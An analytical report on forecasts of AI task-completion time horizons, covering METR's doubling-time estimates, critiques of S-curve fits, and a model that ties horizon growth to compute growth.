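The new figure for the whole period reuses the old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not retest. For models since 2023, the new tasks cut the doubling time by about a fifth. The estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Both changes made the trend line steeper. METR attributes this mainly to the tasks, which probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It switched to new testing software at the same time, but found that this made relatively little difference.

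On the original tasks, the interval for models since 2023 includes the long-run doubling time of 196 days, so those data are compatible with no change. The interval on the new tasks excludes 196 days, so a revision that METR considered modest was enough to make the doubling time appear to have changed. The intervals also don't account for the small number of models used to fit the trend, because METR calculates them by resampling tasks and runs.

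According to the blog post *METR Time Horizons*, the revision meant that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from 3.3-fold. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once developers could no longer rapidly raise the share of compute they spent on reinforcement learning, the main method for training models to reason.

The slowdown had not appeared by late 2026. METR published its latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that the new task set includes much longer tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks in this set that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months (110 days).

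### What each rate implies for a one-month task

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. New employees often start to be useful after about that long, so a model with this horizon might pick up the context of a job as a person does. The time until models reach it is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(167/*h*), where *h* is today's horizon in hours.

The table applies this formula from two starting points. One is Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, with a horizon of 5.3 hours on the revised tasks. The other is the horizon of one working week, taken as 40 hours, that METR reported in November 2026.

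| Doubling time | Growth per year | One-month horizon, from 5.3 hours in November 2025 | One-month horizon, from 40 hours in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 3.4× | September 2028 | January 2028 |
| 131 days | 6.9× | September 2027 | August 2027 |
| 110 days | 10× | May 2027 | July 2027 |
| 89 days | 17× | February 2027 | May 2027 |

The choice of doubling time moves the date by 19 months for the first starting point but by only eight for the second, because just two doublings remain. The date also depends on the starting horizon. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 was 170 to 729 minutes, a range of about two doublings, or nine months at 131 days per doubling.

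The original paper's central date for this target was mid-2029. The paper added that the date would probably be 2027, or even late 2026, if the faster 2024–2025 trend continued, but it expressed little confidence in a trend based on seven models. Progress so far has been closer to the faster trend.

### Testing for a change in slope

A breakpoint fit has four parameters (a starting level, two slopes and the date of the break), while a straight line has two. One common rule for penalising the extra two, the Bayesian information criterion, gives each fit the score

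*n* ln(*RSS*/*n*) + *k* ln *n*

and prefers the lower one. *RSS* is the sum of squared errors, *n* is the number of models and *k* is the number of parameters.

Time Horizon 1.1 includes 11 models that were the most capable when they came out. With so few points, two extra parameters add 4.8 to the score, so the break must reduce the squared errors by at least 35%. Another standard rule, the Akaike criterion with its correction for small samples, requires a 68% reduction. A break that halved the squared errors would therefore pass only the first test. Both rules are also too lenient here, because neither accounts for the search over break dates.

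A short recent window has the same problem. Suppose seven models come out at even intervals over 16 months, and their horizons scatter around the true trend by about 35%. If the fitted doubling time is 143 days, the 95% interval runs from about 105 to 230 days. That range includes the old estimate of 207 days, so seven models would be too few to show that the trend had changed. METR gives no interval for its estimate of an 89-day doubling time since 2024.

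When Epoch AI looked for accelerations in several capability measures, it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models on one of them, and therefore little power to detect a break. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train on them directly. METR's tasks are similar in this respect, so a faster horizon trend may not mean that AI is improving faster at everything.

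Later measurements are better evidence than any fit to the early ones, because the break date could not have been chosen to fit them. At one doubling every 207 days, the horizon would grow from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 to 40 hours in October 2027. METR reported a 40-hour horizon about 11 months before that. Even if the true figure was 17 hours, the old trend would not have reached it until February 2027. Growth since early 2025 has therefore very likely been faster than the 2019–2025 average. It is less certain when the change happened and whether it was a single step or a gradual acceleration.

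### Measurements at the top of the task set

To estimate a model's horizon well, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it solves. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. Within a year, those tasks had become too easy to measure the best models well.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR warned about this result: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so the set did little to bound the estimate from above.

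The uncertainty in Opus 4.6's horizon has a large effect on the slope. Lee gives a horizon of 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, which came out 14 months before Opus 4.6. Growth from 40 minutes to the estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6 is a doubling every 102 days. The doubling time would be 147 days if the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was 5 hours, and 64 days if it was 66 hours. Lee concluded in April that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months could be real or a statistical artefact.

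A few tasks can change the estimate considerably. Suppose a model solves half of the 31 long tasks, all of which are about as long as its horizon. Solving three more would raise its success rate to about 60% and, with *β* at 0.86, increase its estimated horizon by about 60%. The lengths of these tasks are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest.

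In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. It added no more models until the November update. As of September, METR had no estimates for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3, so the line had a gap in the period most useful for checking its slope.

Some commentators took the Mythos result to mean that the model had broken the graph. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that this was true only at the 50% level, and that the same tasks would still be hard enough for a test requiring 80% or 95% success. A model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% would have an 80% horizon of roughly three to four hours, a length for which METR has much better data. Historically, the 80% horizon has doubled every 204 days, almost the same as the 207 days for the 50% horizon.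 Marcus also objects that 50% success is a low standard for real work. This is a reason to expect useful automation later than the 50% line implies, but a constant gap between the two horizons does not change the doubling time. METR has not measured a 99% horizon, which would require many more very short tasks and would be sensitive to even a few faulty ones.

### Modelling choices and human times

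Kwa and colleagues resampled their tasks, runs and models, and randomly varied the weights and the human times. They found little chance that the doubling time on their tasks was much longer than eight months. They also found that an exponential fitted the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR did not adopt an S-curve because it saw no slowing from which to estimate a ceiling.

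In March 2026 Alexander Barry published a METR note on how modelling choices affect the horizons. METR's standard method estimates *β* separately for each model, but Barry found that a single shared value predicted held-out results better. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) confirmed this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, where the shared value did better on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. This matters for Marcus's proposal because, if *β* is the same for every model, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon and its trend adds no independent evidence.

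Nguyen and Fithian then dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Difficulty for AI hardly increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rises almost linearly elsewhere. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

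Their result bears on the change in slope, but they do not dispute the exponential trend. By Lee's figures, the best models crossed the flat range between GPT-4 in March 2023 (4 minutes) and o1 in December 2024 (40 minutes), with their horizons doubling about every 190 days. Part of that growth was unusually easy, so progress measured by difficulty would have been slower before 2025 than the chart suggests, and the later speed-up looks larger by that measure.

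The human times contain errors as well, but METR's standard analysis treats them as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in these times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

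If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon is wrong by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. If the factor grows with task length, the estimated doubling time is wrong too. Suppose the true time is proportional to the recorded time raised to a power γ. Then the true doubling time is the estimated one divided by γ. If γ is 1.1, an estimate of 131 days should be 119.

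This could happen if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, who finished them faster than the others would have. ErnestScribbler could not test for this with the public data. A similar distortion appeared when Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems whose completion times engineers had estimated. The doubling time was about 70 days, half the 143 days measured on METR's own tasks for 2024 models. The engineers had underestimated how long the easiest problems would take METR's contractors, which made the weaker models' horizons too short and the growth too steep.

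### Spending per task

Critics also argue that the trend confuses better models with larger budgets. A model can often solve a harder task if it reasons for longer or makes more attempts, and both cost money. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with the METR researcher, discusses whether higher running costs explain the progress. METR's procedure doesn't rule this out, because staff check that each model had enough tokens, the units of text it reads and writes. The horizon therefore reflects what a model can do with ample spending, and that spending may be higher for newer models.

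The size of the effect depends on how much extra spending helps. Suppose the horizon is proportional to spending per task raised to the power ε. If spending triples every year and ε is 0.5, spending alone multiplies the horizon by 1.7 a year. If the measured horizon grows 6.9× a year, better models would then contribute only a factor of 4, and the doubling time at constant spending would be 183 days instead of 131. These inputs are hypothetical, but they show that rising budgets could account for much of the apparent acceleration. Growth from this source would end once running the AI cost as much as hiring a person.

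The main reply is that longer tasks also cost more when people do them. If the horizon and the cost both double, AI is as cheap relative to human labour as it was before. METR has proposed a measure that compares the two directly, called the expenditure horizon, which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes. It is the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper below that budget and the person is cheaper above it.

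METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that human contributors spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1% gain in speed, though it considers this figure very uncertain. Six AI models then worked on an already highly optimised version, each with a budget of up to $10,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 sped it up by about 1% and 1.5%. The six models' estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

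The newer models did better under the same spending limit, so larger budgets can't fully explain the progress. But at the estimated human rate, $10,000 would buy a gain of about 4%, well above what any of the models achieved. The contest is also a single, unusually well-explored problem, and its results can't be converted into a doubling time. To separate the effect of better models from that of larger budgets in the time-horizon trend, METR would have to run old and new models on its own tasks at several fixed budgets and fit a line for each budget.

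## An S-curve fitted to the time-horizon data

METR's trend line is an exponential, so it has no ceiling. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the same horizons and found that growth had already passed its fastest point, on 6 June 2025. Their curve levels off at three or four hours, but by November 2026 the horizon had reached about 40 hours. Their ceiling was much too low, largely because of how they fitted the curve and because it is hard to estimate a ceiling from horizons that are still growing.

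### One S-curve

Ge and colleagues used the logistic curve:

*h* = *K* / (1 + *e*^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *h* is the time horizon at date *t*, *K* is the ceiling, *r* is the early growth rate and *t*₀ is the midpoint. At the midpoint, or inflection point, the horizon is half of *K* and is gaining hours fastest. The fitted values of *K*, *r* and *t*₀ are those that gave the smallest squared errors for 15 models that METR classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025.

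Kwa and colleagues had also considered an S-curve, but they estimated that its inflection point was far in the future. METR warns on its results page that small differences in early data can produce "wildly different asymptotes" (ceilings).

The paper gives no figure for *K*, but we can estimate it from the inflection date, when the curve is at half its ceiling. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists METR's estimates from that summer: 92 minutes for o3 (lower than the 110 in METR's paper), 110 for Grok 4 and 137 for GPT-5. Interpolating between o3 in April and Grok 4 in July gives about 103 minutes at the inflection on 6 June, which implies a ceiling of about 3.4 hours. The ceiling can't be much higher, because the reported errors are small enough that the curve is within 20 minutes of every model's estimate. It was therefore below 130 minutes when Grok 4 came out, a month after the midpoint,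 so *K* is at most about 4.3 hours.

### Two S-curves multiplied together

Ge and colleagues also proposed an explanation for why growth had looked exponential. They suggest that base models improved quickly while developers scaled up data and model size, and then levelled off as scaling became too expensive. Training models to reason, which began with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, kept the overall trend going. They write the horizon of a reasoning model as a product:

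*h* = *c*₁ · *B*(*t*) · (1 + *c*₂ · *R*(*t*))

*B* is the quality of the base model and *R* is the quality of its reasoning. Both follow S-curves that rise from zero to one, and the constants *c*₁ and *c*₂ set the size of their effects. For a model without reasoning, the last factor is one. In the fit, the inflection point for base models falls on 21 November 2024. The one for reasoning falls on 6 June 2026, more than six months after the last model in the data.

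They support this with a theorem about a simplified case, in which capability is the product of *k* identical S-curves with midpoints spaced α apart. When quantities multiply, their relative growth rates add. Each S-curve contributes a rate of 1 well before its midpoint and almost nothing well after it. The product therefore grows as *e*^(*kx*) before the first midpoint, where *x* is time. After that, its growth rate is roughly *k* − *x*/α, which falls steadily to zero at the last midpoint, where the product levels off.

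The theorem therefore describes growth that slows throughout its middle phase, although a short stretch would look straight on a logarithmic chart. It also assumes that every technology is improving exponentially from the start, including those that take off much later. The factor 1 + *c*₂*R* in the fitted model is more realistic, because reasoning has almost no effect before it takes off. With factors like this, growth can stay exponential on average. If each new technology multiplies the horizon by ten and a new one takes off every 14 months, the horizon doubles about every 4.2 months as long as new technologies keep arriving.

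The predicted plateau therefore depends on the assumption that no third technology follows reasoning. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to people who know the field to judge how likely another breakthrough is. They also say that the multiplicative form needs much more validation.

### Why the errors favoured an S-curve

The paper compares five specifications by their mean squared error on the 15 horizons. It doesn't give units for the errors, but they must be square minutes. If they were square hours, even the best curve's typical error would be larger than the longest horizon in the data.

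| Specification | What the fit optimised | Mean squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | Squared error in horizon | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Product of S-curves | Likelihood of task results | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | Squared error in log horizon | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Product of flexible curves (splines) | Likelihood of task results | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Product of exponentials | Likelihood of task results | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

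The single S-curve has by far the lowest error in this table, but it is the only curve that Ge and colleagues fitted by minimising that error. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. The difference matters because the horizons range from two seconds to more than two hours. A 10% error on GPT-5's 137 minutes adds 188 square minutes to the total, while a hundredfold error on GPT-2, 200 seconds instead of two, would add only 11. On a logarithmic scale, the hundredfold error would count about 2,300 times as much as the 10% one.

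Models from before 2024 therefore have almost no effect on a least-squares fit in minutes. The fit depends mostly on the newest models, which also have the largest errors in minutes. Ge and colleagues point out that horizons since o1-preview rose in a nearly straight line when plotted in hours, as the middle of an S-curve does. But that stretch contains only eight models, and a noisy exponential could easily produce it.

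The early data are evidence against a single S-curve. A logistic curve's relative growth rate can only fall, but METR measured faster growth since 2024 than over the whole period. A single logistic curve fits the recent horizons this well only because the method gives so little weight to the older ones.

The table is also weak evidence about the product models. The product of exponentials includes METR's exponential as a special case, with *c*₂ set to zero, so some choice of parameters must give it an error of 340 or less. Its actual error was more than eight times that, because the fit optimised a different quantity. The result therefore can't show that exponential growth fits the horizons poorly. Ge and colleagues warn that the comparison is unfair because the fitting methods differ, and that they measured every error on the data they used for fitting.

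The date of an inflection also depends on the vertical scale. A curve that is logistic in hours bends downwards everywhere when plotted in log hours, so it has no inflection on that scale. Similarly, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that the steep curve of time horizons and the nearly straight line of the Epoch Capabilities Index show essentially the same trend with a transformed vertical axis.

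### Why early data cannot fix a ceiling

Well before the midpoint, the exponential term in the logistic formula is much larger than one, and the curve is approximately

*h* ≈ *K* · *e*^(−*r*·*t*₀) · *e*^(*r*·*t*)

*K* and *t*₀ appear only in the product *K* · *e*^(−*r*·*t*₀). Early data can determine this product and the growth rate *r*, but not *K* and *t*₀ separately, so a higher ceiling with a later midpoint fits just as well.

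Suppose the horizon doubles every four months, so that *r* is 0.173 per month. Two S-curves with ceilings of 10 and 1,000 hours follow the same exponential at first if their midpoints are ln(100)/0.173 ≈ 27 months apart. The table compares both curves with that exponential.

| Exponential | Months later | S-curve with 10-hour ceiling | S-curve with 1,000-hour ceiling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
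| 0.5 hours | 0 | 0.48 hours | 0.50 hours | 4.7% |
| 2 hours | 8 | 1.7 hours | 2.0 hours | 17% |
| 10 hours | 17 | 5.0 hours | 9.9 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 25 | 8.0 hours | 38 hours | 79% |

When the exponential reaches half an hour, the S-curves with ceilings of 10 and 1,000 hours differ by less than 5%. If individual models scatter around the trend by about 35%, the gap between the curves stays within that scatter for roughly another year. The curves don't differ by a factor of two until 17 months after the half-hour point, when the curve with the 10-hour ceiling reaches its midpoint.

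The precision of *K* depends on how much of the curve the data cover. In the best case, where the forecaster already knows the early curve exactly, a single reading *h* with relative error *s* gives *K* with a relative error of about *s* · *K*/*h*. The error in *K* is then about twice the error in the reading at half the ceiling, and about 20 times at 5% of the ceiling. At 5%, a reading with a 35% error would leave *K* uncertain by about 700%, so it would provide practically no information about the ceiling. In practice the forecaster must also estimate *r* from the same data, so the true uncertainty is larger.

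This is a serious problem for the June 2026 inflection, because the data end before it. A stronger eventual effect of reasoning, *c*₂, with a later midpoint would have fitted the existing models almost as well. The paper gives no interval for the date. The single S-curve's midpoint lies inside the data, so the formula suggests a tolerable error for *K*, but this holds only if growth is logistic. Only three of the 15 models came out after that midpoint.

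### Horizons measured afterwards

On 19 December 2025, METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart, with a result above the S-curve's ceiling. Ge and colleagues' preprint is dated 9 February 2026, but their data ended in November.

| Model | Added to METR's chart | Horizon | 95% interval | Multiple of 3.4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours | 1.6 |
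| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours | 3.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours | at least 4.7 |

The interval for Opus 4.5 includes 3.4 hours, so that result alone could not rule out the ceiling. The next two results could, and Opus 4.6 appeared on the chart 11 days after the preprint's date. Part of the difference is due to METR's revised tasks, which raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage gives 5.3 hours, or 6.7 hours with the highest estimate of *K*. Both are below the entire interval for Mythos Preview reported in The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to the same article, but the results were still enough to put the horizon well above four hours.

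The product of S-curves allows more growth. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, when METR's long-run trend is at roughly four to six hours. By then both S-curves have passed their midpoints, so each can at most double. The horizon could therefore at most quadruple, reaching no more than 24 hours even if it starts from six. The limit is probably much lower, because the base-model curve would be close to its top.

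In November, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's first results from after the predicted inflection, with the horizon at about 40 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The individual horizons are too uncertain to rule out any slowing around June. Given the interval for Mythos Preview, the horizon could have grown almost fivefold between that model and the 40-hour result, or fallen slightly. But 40 hours is well above the S-curve's predicted plateau.

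Other measures give a mixed picture. Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, according to METR findings reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites OpenAI's data on real research tasks, where the 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. METR's November tests also included tasks that depend on judgement, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Progress on checkable tasks may therefore not carry over to other work, but a low score or slower growth on that work is not evidence of the ceiling in the paper.

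METR's long-run trend was also too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR employee, calculates that the trend, extended from Opus 4.5, implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The horizon reported in November was about twice that, and about 12 times the single S-curve's ceiling.

### What the paper set out to show

Ge and colleagues write that they aimed to "highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. The conference version, *Position*, states the same aim and calls for better methods of evaluating AI forecasts, although its subtitle is the unqualified claim that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially.

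Ge and colleagues' aim is easier to defend than their fitted curves. A good exponential fit to past horizons can't rule out a ceiling some way above them, and METR's explanation of unstable asymptotes supports this. METR's forecast also proved unreliable, although growth was faster than it predicted, not slower. Ge and colleagues were right to ask for forecasts to be compared with later data, but their own curves did badly in that comparison.

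But the fit doesn't establish the paper's stronger claim, that the data do not support exponential growth even over short periods. If the data are too limited to rule out a plateau, they are also too limited to date an inflection to a particular day in June 2025. The paper would have been more useful if it had reported the range of ceilings that fit almost equally well, from a few hours to thousands of hours, with the forecast for each.

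### Other S-curve forecasts

Researchers have fitted logistic curves to technologies for decades. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on canals, railways, US energy production and the density of Intel's chips. Canals and railways are easier to fit than AI because their growth had largely finished, so the data included the ceiling.

Jin and colleagues modeled the history of AI as a sum of several logistic curves, one for each wave of technology. They fitted the model to the cumulative number of notable AI systems from 1950 to 2023 and checked it against counts of AI papers. They found that the current wave would grow fastest around 2024 and, without a fundamental innovation, fade around 2035–2040. They concluded that a technological singularity, in which AI comprehensively surpasses people and improves explosively, was unlikely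 in the foreseeable future.

This forecast has the same problem with ceilings, since the fitted peak comes only a year after the data end. Jin and colleagues calculate their intervals with a formula like the one for a straight-line regression, which leaves out the uncertainty in each ceiling. They also argue for a logistic curve over an exponential because it fits the number of papers on language models more closely. But a logistic curve with a high enough ceiling is practically an exponential, so its best fit can hardly be worse than an exponential's. A count of papers or systems measures activity in the field, which could level off while the systems keep improving.

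Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* collects forecasts that predicted a levelling-off too soon. The United Nations repeatedly projected that birth rates would level off in countries where they kept falling. The World Energy Outlook repeatedly projected that yearly solar installations would stop growing, but they continued to rise. The essay puts Ge and colleagues' curve at the top of its list. These are selected failures, so they can't show how often such forecasts go wrong. The essay also includes a case in which growth did stop. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engines and then levelled off at about 3,500 km/h.

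An engineer could have predicted that limit from the physics of the engines, and Astral Codex Ten argues that understanding the process is the best way to forecast a ceiling. The time-horizon data alone can't explain the process. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's statistical model doesn't use release dates, so the exponential trend is a purely empirical pattern.

For a process that nobody understands, the essay suggests assuming that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. If a trend has lasted *T* years, the chance that it ends within the next *t* years is *t*/(*T* + *t*). Counting from 2019 gives *T* = 7 and a 22% chance of a change within two years. If the faster growth that began around 2024 counts as a new trend, *T* is only about two years and the chance rises to 50%, but the change could be a speedup or a slowdown.

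## A forecast that ties time horizons to compute growth

METR's trend line and the S-curves have the date as their only input, so they cannot show what would happen if compute grew more slowly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker (November 2025), presents a model in which time horizons grow in proportion to compute. In that model, slower compute growth delays some milestones by years.

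### From two equations to one ratio

One equation makes the time horizon a function of effective compute:

*h* = *F*(*S* · *C*)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, *S* is algorithmic efficiency and *C* is training compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume nothing about *F* except that it is smooth. The other equation describes research:

d*S*/d*t* ∝ *S*^(1−β) · *E*^λ

The relative growth rate of efficiency, *S*, is proportional to *E*^λ · *S*^(−β). Here *E* is the compute a developer uses for experiments, λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

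Taking the logarithm of *h* and differentiating combines the equations. The growth rate of the horizon is η times the sum of the growth rates of *C* and *S*, where η is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more effective compute.

Next, suppose *E* grows at a constant rate. More experiments speed up efficiency growth and harder ideas slow it down, until the two effects balance and efficiency grows at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*. If λ is one and compute grows fourfold a year, half of any gap between the actual and balanced growth rates closes in about six months, so the model leaves out the adjustment period.

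If training and experiments also take constant shares of a developer's total research compute, *C* and *E* both grow at the same rate as the total:

horizon growth = η · (1 + λ/β) · compute growth

Between 2019 and 2025, horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates. Since λ and β are constants, η must have been constant too, which requires *F* to be a power law. If *F* stays a power law, the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth stays the same, and a forecaster can multiply it by any projection of compute growth to project horizon growth.

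For OpenAI, the lines for time horizon and compute had nearly the same slope on a logarithmic chart, so the ratio of their slopes is about one. If compute grows 4× a year, horizons also grow 4× a year and double every six months. Halving the growth rate means halving its logarithm, so 4× a year becomes 2× (and 9× would become 3×), and horizons double once a year. If the slowdown begins when the horizon is 10 hours, a one-month horizon (167 hours) is about four doublings away and takes about four years to reach instead of two.

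### No runaway progress, by assumption

Compute is the only input to research in this model. More research by AI systems does not raise *S* any faster, because the equation has no term for it. With *E* fixed, the equation becomes the growth law with a feedback exponent of −β, which is always negative, so runaway efficiency growth is impossible.

Whitfill and colleagues say their model applies only if compute is the main bottleneck in research, or until software alone starts to drive runaway progress. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that there is a good chance compute would not be such a bottleneck. Adding human researchers to the equation changes little in Whitfill and colleagues' rough calculation, where halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The calculation leaves out AI labour, whose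 growth could depend on AI progress itself.

### The experiment behind the power law

The model predicts that, for a fixed training method, the logarithm of the horizon rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share nearly the same training methods. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred other horizons from benchmark scores.

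The fit used 30 data points, with one shared slope and a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for the starting levels. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because all the Llama models had trained on the same amount of text, which was too little for the largest one to use its compute well. Adjusting for this raised the explained share to 95% and gave a slope of about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

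The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute, but according to the paper it is not decisive, because it comes from only two families and the line still bends slightly. The experiment also tests only *F*, not the research equation. If λ/β is 0.95, an estimate the paper cites for OpenAI, nearly half of compute's effect on horizons comes through the research equation.

### A seven-year delay

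The researchers estimated OpenAI's past spending on training and experiments from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, then converted the dollars into computing operations. They based future compute on OpenAI's own spending forecasts to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025, and assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. Projected compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows.

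In the model's forecast, AI systems reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability, they reach it seven years later than the trend implies. This delay is longer because the 80% horizon is roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon, so reaching one month takes about 2.3 more doublings, all at the slower rate.

The slower rate rests on little evidence, because the forecast assumes that compute will keep growing indefinitely after 2030 at its 2029–2030 rate, which comes from a single year of one company's internal plan. By the paper's rounded dates, the slowdown delays a one-week horizon by two years and a one-month horizon by four. These horizons are about two doublings apart, so each doubling in the slow period takes about a year longer than the usual seven months, or roughly 19 months.

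The delays grow if the bend in the experimental data is real. If η falls as compute rises, the projected delay in reaching the one-week horizon at 50% reliability is seven years instead of two.

### Inputs that grew together

Compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates, but so did OpenAI's staff, at about 1.6× a year. Any other steadily growing input would fit the horizons equally well, so we can't use the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth to work out how much horizons would have grown without more compute.

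The paper estimates that efficiency grew about 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval from 1.9× to 37×. Suppose training compute grew 4× a year over the same period and horizons doubled every six months. Efficiency may have grown because developers ran more experiments, as the model assumes, or because new ideas, more researchers and better data raised it 3.5× a year regardless of how many experiments they ran. Both explanations fit the past exactly, but they give different forecasts.

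| Future compute growth | Doubling time if efficiency follows compute | Doubling time if efficiency grows regardless |
|---|---|---|
| 4× a year | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2× a year | 12 months | 8 months |
| None | lengthens without limit | 13 months |

More data from 2019–2025 could not distinguish these forecasts, because compute growth never slowed enough for them to diverge. Other evidence for a link between efficiency and compute is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found scale-dependent gains, which support the link, but Epoch AI observed progress in a year of little compute growth, which counts against it. A better test would compare developers whose compute grew at very different rates. A developer could also cut compute for randomly chosen research teams and measure their progress.

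### How fast compute is growing

Compute growth at the leading companies has not slowed yet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4× a year from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, as its data-centre capacity rose from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that compute spending was growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI.

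The industry that supplies them is growing more slowly. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

OpenAI and Anthropic can outgrow the industry only by taking a larger share of its output. They had perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives an illustration in which they start with 20% and grow 4× a year while the world total grows 3×, which gives them about 80% within five years. After that, they could keep growing 4× a year only if the industry more than doubled its capital spending every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch considers that feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

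In 2025 Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued in a piece for Epoch AI that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a very large data centre takes two to three years and a new chip factory four to five. Investors also want to see returns from one stage before they pay for the next. If the trend at the time continued, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but Edelman and Ho expected these delays to push that to about 2035. They noted that some projects go much faster, such as xAI's first Colossus data centre, which took 122 days.

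Money seems less likely to be the immediate limit. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) documents nearly $50 billion of debt for a programme that Anthropic announced when its yearly revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for chips alone. The chipmaker Broadcom agreed to cover part of any losses on $30 billion of that, and investors lent the other $4.5 billion without its support, at a higher interest rate. But this is one company's experience during a boom, and the largest data-centre owners have less room to fund their spending from their own income. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of five of them was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

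With the ratio at one, the model converts each of these growth rates directly into a doubling time for horizons.

| Compute growth per year | Basis | Horizon doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | OpenAI's computing power, 2023–2025 | 6 months |
| 2.5× | AI chips sold per quarter since 2024 | 9 months |
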